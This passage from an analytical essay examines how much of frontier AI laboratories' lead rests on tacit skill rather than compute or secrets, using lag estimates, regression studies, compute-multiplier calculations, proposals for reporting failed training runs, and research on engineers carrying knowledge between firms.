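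Some insights are tricks that an employee could explain in a few sentences, and others are training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. The same insight often exists in several forms. For example, a training recipe can be in the code, internal documents and its developers' heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The mechanism is so compact that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

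This suggests that much of what is valuable could be written down. But the report relies on the judgement of 20 experts and on famous examples. An insight usually becomes famous only after someone has written it down, so the examples would not include a skill that nobody has managed to describe. The report also says that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, so the recipe alone would not be enough for a thief without that talent.

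Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts more weight on know-how. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an August 2025 podcast episode, the interviewer John Collison reminded him that he had recently talked about $100 million secrets that were only a few lines of code. Amodei agreed that some secrets are like that, but he thinks that as the field matures, it is becoming more about "know-how and ability to build complex objects". He said that other companies usually discover the simple ideas before long, while know-how tends to be collective and harder to leak.

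Some of what Amodei had in mind is not tacit. One of his examples was something very hard to implement that Anthropic has already implemented, which a rival could get by copying the code. Another was work that is "a pain to do", which mostly takes money and patience. Knowledge can also be collective without being tacit. Anthropic compartmentalises its secrets, so staff learn only what they need to know. If fifty engineers each know one page of a fifty-page document, none of them can leak the whole document, even though all of it is written down.

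Simple ideas can matter a lot even if rivals soon rediscover them. Suppose a company has one new idea a month and its rivals find each idea four months later. The company always has about four ideas that its rivals lack. Its whole lead could consist of simple ideas, as long as it keeps having them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might do so for years.

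Later in the interview, Amodei explained why customers find that models from different companies behave differently. He compared training a model to baking a cake, because one chef can't make a cake exactly the way another does. He was not making a claim about tacit knowledge, though the comparison sounds like one. A rival only needs a model that is just as good, even if it isn't identical. Several of the laser builders succeeded with electrodes quite unlike the ones they were trying to copy.

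Amodei is one of the few people with access to a closed laboratory's knowledge, so his testimony deserves weight. But he also has an incentive to tell his company's investors that its lead is hard to copy. He gave no figures, and he didn't distinguish tacit skill from well-guarded code.

### What an insider learns

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the value of inside information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He guesses that all the private information that comes with a job at a frontier AI company would be as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise know in about 2.5 months. He says this is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked.

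Shlegeris counts only information that would help him make AI go well, such as how companies train a model's character and what tends to go wrong. For this purpose, he considers technical advances in algorithms and architecture the least important inside information. For example, a better learning-rate schedule could be almost useless to him even if it were worth a fortune to a rival company. He also hears rumours and talks to company researchers all the time, so someone without those sources would learn much more than he would from taking a job at an AI company.

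He does claim more broadly that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce". He argues that open-weight models aren't far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. His examples of important past secrets are the scaling law from Hoffmann's team, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before DeepMind published it, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company kept secret for ten months. Both could be explained to an outsider in a few minutes, so they were withheld rather than tacit knowledge, and they are no longer secret.

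A new employee could read every internal document in her first month and still be unable to manage a large training run. By Shlegeris's measure, she would already have most of the benefit of working there. The 2.5-month estimate therefore covers what insiders could tell him and sets no upper bound on the advantage they get from practical skill.

### Comparing 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure companies' advantages from the models themselves. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They estimated the computation used to train each model as $c = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. They then fitted the equation

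$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta\log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 when the score is 50%. The term $\delta$ depends on the model's release date and represents progress that all developers share. The term $\nu$ depends on the company that made the model, and $\varepsilon$ is what is left over for that particular model.

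They estimated $\beta$ at 0.79, so ten times more computation adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%. We can use this estimate to convert any other effect into a compute multiplier, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given score. DeepSeek's company effect is 0.28, which gives a multiplier of $10^{0.28/0.79}$, or about 2.3, so DeepSeek needed less than half as much computation as a typical small developer to reach the same score. Microsoft's multiplier was about 60.

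The finding about the frontier comes from comparing the best model in the first part of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, with the best in the last part, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. The table shows how Mertens and colleagues divide this improvement, with approximate conversions into computation.

| Source of the change | Change in log-odds | Equivalent change in computation |
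|---|---|---|
| More computation | +2.9 | 5,000 times more |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | 7.5 times more |
| Company effect | +0.3 | 2 times more |
| This particular model | −1.3 | 45 times less |
| Total (after rounding) | +2.5 | |

They conclude that computation explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it.

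The comparison explains why the best models improved between the releases of the two models, which were well over a year apart. It doesn't explain how far a company is ahead of its rivals at a given time, so it doesn't show that tacit skill accounts for at most 10–20% of a closed laboratory's advantage. If two companies both increased their computation 5,000-fold, but one was always slightly better at using it, computation would explain nearly all the progress at both companies and none of the difference between them.

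The company effects are closer to what we want, but they are very imprecise for the closed laboratories. OpenAI's estimated multiplier over small developers is about 10, but if we take the standard error at face value, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 550. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. OpenAI comes out about twice as efficient as Meta when all 809 models are used, and about 31 times as efficient when only the 61 larger models from major developers are used. The closed companies in the sample mostly trained very large models, so it is hard to tell whether a high score came from the amount of computation or from the company.

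The computation figures for the closed models are also estimates by outsiders. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about $4 \times 10^{27}$ operations. If this is ten times too high, the 2.9 attributed to more computation falls by about 0.8, and the puzzling penalty of 1.3 for the particular model shrinks by the same amount.

Even a precise estimate of the company effect would not measure skill. Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets, fine-tuning strategies, teacher models and "engineering excellence" as possible sources of the effect, and the equation can't separate them. A teacher model is a large model whose outputs help to train a smaller one. The smaller model benefits from the computation that went into its teacher, but the equation counts only the smaller model's own computation, which makes that model look very efficient.

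The leftover differences between models probably have equally mixed causes. Among the ten main developers, after allowing for company and release period, models at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. Skill shared across a whole company can't explain this spread, because everyone in the company would have it. Some of the spread may come from differences between teams, but some models were probably specialised for work that MMLU-Pro doesn't test, and some experiments presumably turned out badly. If causes like these can produce a 41-fold spread around a company's average, a tenfold difference between two companies is weak evidence that one has more skilled engineers.

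The opposite problem is that controlling for computation can hide skill. Suppose two companies buy identical clusters. One keeps its cluster running almost all the time, while the other loses half its time to crashes and failed runs. The first can train its model with twice as much computation, so the equation attributes its better score to computation, even though the companies differed only in skill. The formula also counts only the tokens used to train the finished model. It omits the trillion tokens that Hugging Face threw away when it restarted SmolLM3's training, and the experiments that helped a team choose its settings.

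The study also leaves out reasoning models, because the computation they use while answering would distort the comparison. Including the ten excluded models reduces the share of frontier progress attributed to scale, though scale remains the biggest factor. Reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, where the DAPO team's experience suggests that small details can matter a great deal. The sample therefore misses some of the models where a company's know-how could have mattered most.

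### Four months behind

Another approach is to measure how long others take to catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is generous, because a model can count as level with one that scores slightly higher. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6,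 released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag grew to six months.

Other measurements give similar results, though the lag varies with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. By August, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the newest open models could do many of the coding tasks that had made closed models commercially successful.

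A lag in months reflects all four sources of advantage combined. Closed laboratories generally have more compute, and the lag would probably be shorter if they didn't. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about one-eleventh of its figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored almost the same, at 148.2. Better methods don't seem to explain the whole elevenfold difference. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate of progress that cuts the necessary computation by a factor of about three a year, or about 1.7 over the time between the two models.

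If these figures are right, Moonshot got much more out of its computation than OpenAI did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI had a large advantage in skill. But Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. It also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve their scores on public ones. The comparison is still some evidence against closed laboratories having a large, exclusive skill at turning computation into performance.

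The biggest complication is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. An open developer can send a closed model thousands of difficult questions and train its own model on the answers. Its model then gains some of the closed model's capability without its engineers learning how the closed laboratory produced it. They are like the British laboratory that gave up trying to build a laser and bought one. Shlegeris thinks open-weight models were probably trained with substantial amounts of distillation, and he notes that the gap in capability therefore understates how far behind the open developers' algorithms are.

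### How large the tacit part could be

A rough equation shows what the lag can and can't tell us. Let $G$ be the measured lag in months. Let $C$, $A$, $M$ and $T$ be the months that open developers lose because closed laboratories have better compute, artefacts, withheld methods and tacit skill, and let $D$ be the months they save through distillation. Then

$$G = C + A + M + T - D.$$

If closed laboratories are at least as well off in each of the first three respects, $C$, $A$ and $M$ can't be negative, so

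$$T \le G + D.$$

With a lag of four months and no distillation, tacit skill could account for four months at most. If distillation saves open developers six months, tacit skill could account for as many as ten. Nobody has published a good estimate of this saving, $D$, so the measured lag doesn't set a firm upper limit. The limit also rises if closed laboratories have better models that they haven't released, which Epoch AI says sometimes happens.

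The equation is only a guide, because the sources of the advantage interact. Skill is worth more to a company with a large cluster, since a mistake on a large run wastes more money. Such a company can also replace some skill with extra experiments.

None of these measurements gives a lower limit above zero for $T$. The company effects that Mertens and colleagues found for OpenAI and Anthropic are statistically compatible with no advantage, and a four-month lag could come entirely from compute and withheld methods. Other evidence, such as the laser builders' failures and Amodei's testimony, suggests that $T$ is above zero but doesn't provide an estimate in months.

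$T$ covers only the tacit skill that closed laboratories have and the best open developers lack, so it could be small even if training a frontier model takes a lot of tacit skill. Moonshot and DeepSeek have trained many large models, and their engineers have presumably acquired much of the same judgement through practice. We can infer from the short lag that the skill is not exclusive to the closed laboratories, but we can infer little about how long a newcomer would take to learn it.

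For established rivals, the most useful new evidence would be about distillation. If closed laboratories stopped others from training on their models' outputs and open models still stayed about four months behind, $D$ would be small and tacit skill could be worth a few months at most. If the lag grew to a year, data, withheld methods or skill would account for more of the advantage than the current figure suggests, though it would still be unclear how much of that was tacit.

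## What does tacit knowledge do to estimates of the gap that rest on disclosures?

Test scores can show how far one group of developers trails another. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. But scores don't show how much of a lag would disappear if the leaders published their methods. An analyst can estimate that by comparing what each side has disclosed, which gives a disclosure-based gap estimate.

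The analyst lists the parts of a training pipeline, marks the ones that someone has described in public, and treats the rest as the gap. A rough estimate is the number of unmarked parts. For a more careful estimate, the analyst assigns each part a compute multiplier and multiplies together those of the unmarked parts.

Consider an invented closed laboratory that needs only a sixth of the computation its rivals need to reach the same score.

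| Part | Public? | True multiplier | Analyst's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Training data | No | 2 | 2 |
| Withheld methods | No | 2 | 2 |
| Tacit skill | Not on her list | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | 4 |

Even if the analyst values the data and methods perfectly, she estimates a fourfold gap instead of a sixfold one, because she can't list skills that nobody has described.

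### Published parts that readers can't reproduce

Now suppose the laboratory publishes its data and methods in full. The analyst marks both as public and concludes that the gap has closed, because she assumes that anyone who can read a description can carry it out. But rivals still need 1.5 times as much computation. Similarly, an analyst checking the Russian sapphire work in 1990 would have marked the greasing of the thread as public because Braginsky's book mentioned it, yet the Glasgow group was still using the wrong grease in 1998.

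Formal models can make the same assumption. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write a model's performance as

$$p = f_a(b),$$

where $b$ is the amount of computation and $f_a$ is the efficiency of the available algorithms. In the simplest version, every developer has the same $f_a$, so a newcomer benefits from each improvement as soon as everyone else does. Pilz and colleagues later allow for proprietary advances, and they mention in a footnote that large training runs need talented researchers. But skill has no term of its own in the formula.

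### Secrets that rivals already know

An estimate based on disclosures overstates the gap when rivals know something that nobody has published. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists three ways they can learn it: researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made only limited information public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes with several times less computation.

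Rivals also learn from a successful product that something is possible, and a checklist leaves this out. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers told Collins the work took so much patience that nobody would believe in the laser without knowing it could work. He added, "Once you know it will go you can do it."

If rivals of the invented laboratory had already rediscovered all its withheld methods, the true gap would be $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, but the analyst would still say 4. If they had rediscovered methods worth 1.5 of the 2, the true gap would be

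$$2 \times \frac{2}{1.5} \times 1.5 = 4,$$

and her estimate would be right by accident. She would have missed the tacit skill and overvalued the secrets by the same factor.

The parts with the largest multipliers could easily be the ones rivals already have. RAND notes that a compact, widely applicable method is valuable but hard to keep secret. But rivals who know a method may still be behind. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a new training run, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving.

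### Shortfalls blamed on secrets

Suppose instead that the analyst starts with the measured sixfold advantage. She knows that the laboratory withholds its data and methods, so she attributes the whole advantage to them. She would then expect a leak to eliminate the advantage, but rivals would still have a 1.5-fold disadvantage that they could remove only through practice or hiring.

It is easy to make this mistake when reading Mertens and colleagues. Their abstract equates "secret sauce" with proprietary techniques, but the company effects they measure also include engineering excellence, which a company can have without secret techniques.

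Academic papers have a similar problem. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) says that when a new model beats an older one, it is hard to tell whether the improvement came from a better design, a supercomputer trying every setting, or a skilled person's tuning.

Withheld details do sometimes cause a gap, and they probably caused much of the 17-point gap between the ByteDance team and DeepSeek. An analyst who knew only the size of that gap could not have told whether withheld details or a lack of practice had caused it.

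### Turning a multiplier into months

If the leader's efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, it improves by $g^t$ in $t$ years. Setting this equal to the multiplier $M$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln M}{\ln g}.$$

The gap in months is how long ago the leader was as efficient as its rival is now. If efficiency triples every year, the sixfold advantage equals a gap of 19.6 months, and the 1.5-fold advantage that remains after publication equals a gap of 4.4 months. The tacit part is about 23% of the total gap in months at any rate of progress, because $\ln 1.5 / \ln 6 \approx 0.23$.

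The 4.4 months does not measure how long a rival would need to learn the skill. The formula gives the same result whether a newcomer would need years of failed runs or could hire someone next week who already has the skill.

The result also depends on a rate that nobody knows well. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), also by Ho, gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 64. A 1.5-fold advantage equals a year of progress at the low end and about five weeks at the high end.

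A later estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold a year. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score $C$ for each model and related it to the training computation $F$:

$$C = k \ln F + b.$$

Here $k$ measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year and the average estimate of $k$ was 0.168, so the annual gain was $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

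Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with only four models in each. The first two generations gave annual gains of 5 and 4, but the third gave 20. A lower $k$ means that less of the improvement comes from computation and more from better methods. They distrust the third result but saw no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range is 1 to 50.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold, while Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, estimates how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing capability. That rate is better suited to estimating how soon a follower could reach the leader's present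 level than how long ago the leader was at the follower's level.

| Annual gain | Source | 1.5-fold advantage | Sixfold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 paper | 4.4 months | 19.6 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.7 months | 12 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.1 months | 9.3 months |
| 60 | MIRI | 1.2 months | 5.3 months |

Ho says that one of his papers assumed all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, which he calls clearly false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the paper's estimated rate of software progress much too high or much too low. An analyst who uses such a rate to measure a gap between laboratories is relying on a calculation that assumed their software was equally good.

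### Why multiplying the factors is a simplification

The example treats data, methods and tacit skill as independent. But a method may help people less if they have never used it. If newcomers get only a 1.5-fold gain from methods that give the laboratory a twofold gain, publication leaves them with a twofold disadvantage, or 7.6 months at the threefold rate. On the other hand, good code might replace some of the experience that was once needed. If it cut the advantage from tacit skill from 1.5-fold to 1.2-fold, only two months of the gap would remain.

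A multiplier can also depend on the amount of computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times more efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. At 2023 levels of computation, the paper attributes 72% of the gain it measures, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers, and most of the rest to the scaling law from Hoffmann's team.

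Both of these advances are public, so on a checklist they would give the leader no advantage. But if they work better at larger scales, a laboratory with more processors gains more from them than its rivals, even without secrets or special skill. The evidence is not very strong, because the experiments used at most $10^{18}$ operations and the paper extrapolates to $10^{23}$.

The contributions of different factors are also hard to separate. Ho says in the Epoch AI article that he and his co-authors once tried to divide progress between better use of data and better use of parameters. Most of the gain usually seemed to come from better use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. The estimate of total progress was much more stable.

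We should therefore trust a measured total more than its parts, which makes it very hard to find tacit skill by subtraction. Suppose the analyst knows that the total is 6, but her figures for data and methods could each be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5. What is left for tacit skill lies between

$$\frac{6}{2.5 \times 2.5} = 0.96 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{6}{1.5 \times 1.5} = 2.67.$$

So tacit skill could be worth nothing, or it could be the most important of the three. A better estimate needs direct evidence of how difficult the work is.

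### Reporting how hard a run was

Collins proposed that teams report how hard a result was to get, which he called a "second-order measure" of skill. The idea came from Pinch, Collins and Carbone's *Inside Knowledge* (1996), a study of veterinary surgery that proposed a rough measure of a skill's "hardness". In his example for the sapphire work, a team reports that its first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, and that a new sample now takes about 7 runs (range 1 to 13) of two hours each.

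The number of attempts the team needs after its first success is as informative as the number it needed to get there. If a team fails 165 times and then succeeds almost every time, it was probably missing a fact that it could now write down. If it still needs seven attempts for each success, the work still depends on judgement or luck. Collins compares the first kind of skill to riding a bicycle and the second to playing golf.

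An AI developer could report the same things in a short paragraph. For example, it might say that its first stable run at a given size took 14 months and 30 attempts, that its last four models took two to five attempts each, and that repeating a small version of the final run three times gave scores within 1.5 points of each other.

| Measure | What a reader could learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
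| Failed runs before the first success | How long it is worth persevering | A rich laboratory can afford to fail more often |
| Restarts during the final run | How much attention the run needed | Many restarts may only reflect broken hardware |
| Time to first success | How much practice the team needed | It includes time spent waiting for processors |
| Spread across repeated runs | How much of the result was luck | Few teams can afford to repeat a large run |

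Developers would have to agree on what counts as a failure. Stopping a small trial after learning what was needed is not a failure, but abandoning a large run halfway through probably is. Reporting how much computation the abandoned runs used, as well as how many there were, would help to distinguish these cases.

The nearest figure available is how much computation companies use for experiments. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more for experiments than for final training runs, even though they can learn from what others have published. This suggests that reading about a method doesn't remove the need to try it. But the figure doesn't separate failed attempts to copy a method from attempts to improve on it.

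An analyst with second-order measures could replace the "public" mark on her checklist with a record of outside teams' attempts to use the published method. It might show that eight teams tried and five succeeded, with the successful teams taking a median of four months. If all eight had succeeded within a week, she could safely treat that part of the gap as closed.

### Giving different teams the same documents

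A trial could measure the value of experience more directly, and Anand and colleagues ran a small one in image recognition. They asked 31 people to choose settings for the same network, with the same data, type of processor and random seed. Each person had two hours and could adjust up to 15 settings. They then trained the network ten times with each person's final settings and measured its accuracy on new images.

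People with more experience generally did better, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between months of experience and accuracy. They also needed fewer attempts to reach a given accuracy. But skill varied even among the 11 "experts", whose results differed by as much as 5%.

Some of the experts' advantage would have been easy to write down. Most experienced people began with the optional settings at their defaults, while novices started changing them immediately. Everyone who began with the defaults ended with an accuracy above 50%, so a one-line instruction to do the same might have helped the novices a great deal.

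The study is only a rough guide to frontier training. Participants needed just over nine months of experience to count as experts. The novices had none, so they resembled members of the public more than a rival laboratory. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers recruited novices through posters and emails and invited experienced people through their own deep-learning course.

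A trial for language models could recruit some teams that had trained several models and others that had trained none, all with a good general knowledge of machine learning. Every team would get the same report, code, data and processors. Each would have to reach a fixed score with a model of a size the documents don't cover, because a team repeating the original run could copy the settings.

The organisers would record all the computation each team used, including failed runs. If the experienced teams needed 6,000 processor-hours on average and the newcomers needed 9,000, experience would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 1.5. This is not quite the same as the 1.5 in the invented example, because compute multipliers normally count only the final run. The organisers should report the ratio for all runs and the ratio for final runs, since experience might save a team many trials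 without making its final run more efficient.

They could also let half of the newcomer teams, chosen at random, question the people who wrote the documents. If those teams did much better, the documents had probably left out details that the writers didn't realise they needed to include. Afterwards, the experienced teams could write down everything they had done that was not in the documents, and a new group of newcomers could attempt the task with these notes. Any advantage the experienced teams still had would be a better measure of what is hard to write down. Without this step, secrets that experienced engineers had learned in previous jobs could look like tacit skill.

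At $10,000 a run, 12 teams doing 20 runs each would spend $2.4 million on computation. A government or a large laboratory could afford that, but a trial with so few teams could detect only a large difference. Small runs also rarely have the loss spikes and hardware failures of large ones, so the trial might not test some of the experience that matters most at the frontier.

### Why laboratories don't report their failures

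A company that reports 30 failed runs may look incompetent to investors, especially if its competitors report none. The disclosure also helps its rivals, who learn which approaches to avoid and not to give up after ten failures. If nobody checks the figures, a company could exaggerate them to make its lead look harder to copy, or understate them to make its engineers look better.

Academic researchers have less to lose commercially, but their conventions don't encourage such reports either. Collins notes that scientific papers normally leave out how hard the work was. Anand and colleagues show how much the person doing the tuning matters, but even they don't ask researchers to report the number of attempts when they recommend publishing final settings and tuning competing models with equal effort.

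Some open projects publish parts of this information, such as Meta's count of restarts and Hugging Face's figure for time spent on trials and debugging. They do so voluntarily and in different forms, which makes the figures hard to compare. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, main design choices and computing resources for regulators, but it doesn't specifically require them to report failed runs or the time to first success.

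Requiring companies to publish these figures immediately would give them a strong reason to define failure as narrowly as possible. Having them give the run records to an outside auditor might work better. The auditor could apply one definition to every company and publish only totals, after a delay of perhaps a year. By then the totals would be less useful to rivals, but analysts could still use them to check how much practice a published method had required.

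## What knowledge moves when researchers change laboratories?

A company that can't get a rival's published method to work can run more experiments or hire someone who has already made it work. Leading AI researchers change employers often enough to make hiring a realistic option. In the summer of 2026, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that Noam Shazeer had left Google for OpenAI and that John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, had left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab within a year, was reportedly going back to OpenAI.

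### What a recruit brings with her

An engineer who has helped to train three large models and then joins a rival brings several kinds of knowledge with her. She remembers facts, such as the learning rate that worked for a model of a certain size, and she has habits, such as reading samples of a model's answers before she trusts its scores. She knows which ideas her old team tried and dropped, and whom to call when she is stuck. She is also confident that certain results are possible, which can keep her new colleagues going through months of failure, as a similar belief did for the physicists in Glasgow.

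A researcher who changes laboratories can use some of her knowledge on her first day. If she knows that an idea failed, her new team can skip the experiment, although the idea may have failed only because of her old employer's hardware or data. Her other knowledge may depend on things she left behind. She may be good at predicting the results of a large training run from small trials, but have learned to do it using tests that her old company spent years refining. She can't take those tests with her, and she may need a year to build new ones. Her skill at spotting bad training data is not much use until her new employer has a comparable dataset for her to examine.

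What a researcher did in her old job also matters. The laser builders failed when they tried to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built a laser. A manager who sat in every planning meeting may therefore be a worse hire than an engineer who kept the training run going.

Some knowledge is spread across a team. Suppose a training system has ten parts, and a team of 20 engineers has two people who understand each part. If a rival hires five of the 20 at random, the chance that it gets at least one person who understands a given part is

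$$1 - \frac{\binom{18}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} \approx 0.45.$$

By hiring a quarter of the team, the rival gets people who understand four or five of the ten parts on average. If every engineer understood the whole system, the rival would need to hire only one. Dividing up the work protects the old company against poaching, but it also makes departures more damaging. In this example, there is a 48% chance that the five departures leave the company with at least one part that nobody there understands. Its code and documents would make up for some of the loss, since they often contain the same recipe, as RAND's researchers pointed out.

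### Patents by engineers who moved

Before anyone studied AI laboratories, economists and management scholars looked for signs that engineers carry knowledge between firms. They mostly used patents, because a patent names its inventors and lists the earlier patents it builds on.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, followed semiconductor engineers who moved from the United States to South Korea or Taiwan. They matched names on semiconductor patents from 1975 to 1995 and found 78 people who seemed to have patented first in the United States and later in South Korea or Taiwan. After discarding doubtful matches, they were left with 28 engineers, whose 82 later patents cited earlier patents 572 times.

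An engineer who stays in the same field will cite his old employer now and then even if he has learned nothing special there. To allow for this, the team paired each cited patent with a control, a patent of about the same date in the same technical class that the engineer had not cited. If $P_{\text{cit}}$ is the share of cited patents that belong to the former employer, $P_{\text{con}}$ is the share of controls that do, and $n$ is the number of citations, the test statistic is

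$$t = \frac{P_{\text{cit}} - P_{\text{con}}}{\sqrt{\left[P_{\text{cit}}(1-P_{\text{cit}}) + P_{\text{con}}(1-P_{\text{con}})\right]/n}}.$$

With invented shares of 8% and 3%, for example, $t$ would be about 3.7, and chance alone rarely produces a value above 2. The real difference was statistically significant. The engineers kept building on their former employers' work. They also cited other firms from their old region more often than expected, but that difference was not statistically significant. The test treats all 572 citations as independent, but they come from only 28 people, so a few engineers who cited their old firm heavily could account for much of the result.

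An earlier semiconductor study by Almeida and Kogut (1999), which Song and colleagues cite, similarly found that knowledge tended to stay within a region only where engineers often changed jobs inside the region but seldom left it. If people had picked up the knowledge mainly by reading, job changes probably would not have made a difference.

Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, compared a firm's citations to an inventor's old patents before and after it hired her, as a measure of how much it used her earlier ideas. They estimated an average increase of about 219%. A firm that would have cited her old work ten times would cite it about 32 times. Almost half of the increase came from the recruit herself, so roughly ten of the 22 additional citations would be in her own new patents. An earlier version of the paper put the total increase at 202% and found that her share stayed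 surprisingly high over time. This suggests that her colleagues did not quickly absorb what she knew, though the firm may have left that topic to her because she was good at it.

The recruits' old patents were public, so anyone at the hiring firm could have read them for years, yet the firm used them much more after the inventor arrived. The inventor may have known which ideas were worth pursuing or how to make them work, neither of which would be obvious from a patent. But the increase could also come from a firm's decision to enter a new field, which would lead it both to hire people from that field and to cite its patents. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effect of the recruit from the effect of that decision.

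The people who move are also not typical. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, found that the quality of their work partly affected whether they left. If rivals mostly hire the best inventors, a firm may do better after hiring one because of her ability, even if she brings nothing from IBM that she couldn't have worked out herself.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found in *Learning-by-Hiring* that firms were more likely to acquire knowledge through a recruit when they were less tied to their established methods, when the recruit's expertise was far from their own, and when she worked outside their core business. By this reasoning, an experienced pretraining engineer should bring more knowledge to a new laboratory than to another frontier laboratory that already has 50 people like her. However, a recruit's knowledge is also harder to detect in patents when it is close to what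 the firm already knows.

### How Samsung learned to make memory chips

The case studies in the same research describe how Samsung obtained chip designs before it had people with the relevant know-how. When Samsung entered the memory-chip business in 1983, NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel all refused its requests for licences. Micron Technology, then a start-up in financial trouble, agreed to license its chip designs and the masks used to print them, but was very reluctant to reveal any know-how that would help Samsung design later chips.

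Samsung also opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley that year and staffed it with Korean engineers from companies such as IBM, Intel and National Semiconductor. Korean chipmakers sometimes paid such recruits three or four times what they paid their chief executives. Samsung's engineers had mastered the licensed design and production process for a 64K chip in six months, though competitors had predicted that the company would need more than three years to make one. Ten months after that, the laboratory had its own design for the next chip, which was rated better than the one Samsung had licensed from Micron.

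In 1989, 14 of Samsung's 36 development team leaders had worked abroad. Another 14 had graduate degrees from American universities but had never worked for an American company, and the other eight had neither studied nor worked abroad. So most of the leaders had never worked at a foreign firm, though most had trained in the country that led the field. The share of returnees in key posts fell as Samsung took the lead and its Korean-trained engineers gained experience.

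This is consistent with recruits bringing tacit knowledge and passing it on by working alongside others, but other things may also have helped Samsung. It spent 12.6% of its sales on research in 1987. It was also the first memory-chip company to adopt two new generations of manufacturing equipment, so the equipment makers gave it full technical support to prove that their machines worked. In addition, researchers wrote about Samsung because it succeeded, and they would have been less likely to study a company that hired the same kind of engineers and failed.

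### What the large studies of AI hiring can show

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of about 535 million employment records to trace AI workers' moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. It builds separate networks for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia.

They scored each firm with PageRank, a formula that Google's founders developed for ranking web pages. A firm gets more credit for recruits who come from firms that themselves score highly:

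$$R_i = \frac{0.15}{n} + 0.85 \sum_j R_j \, \frac{w_{ji}}{s_j}.$$

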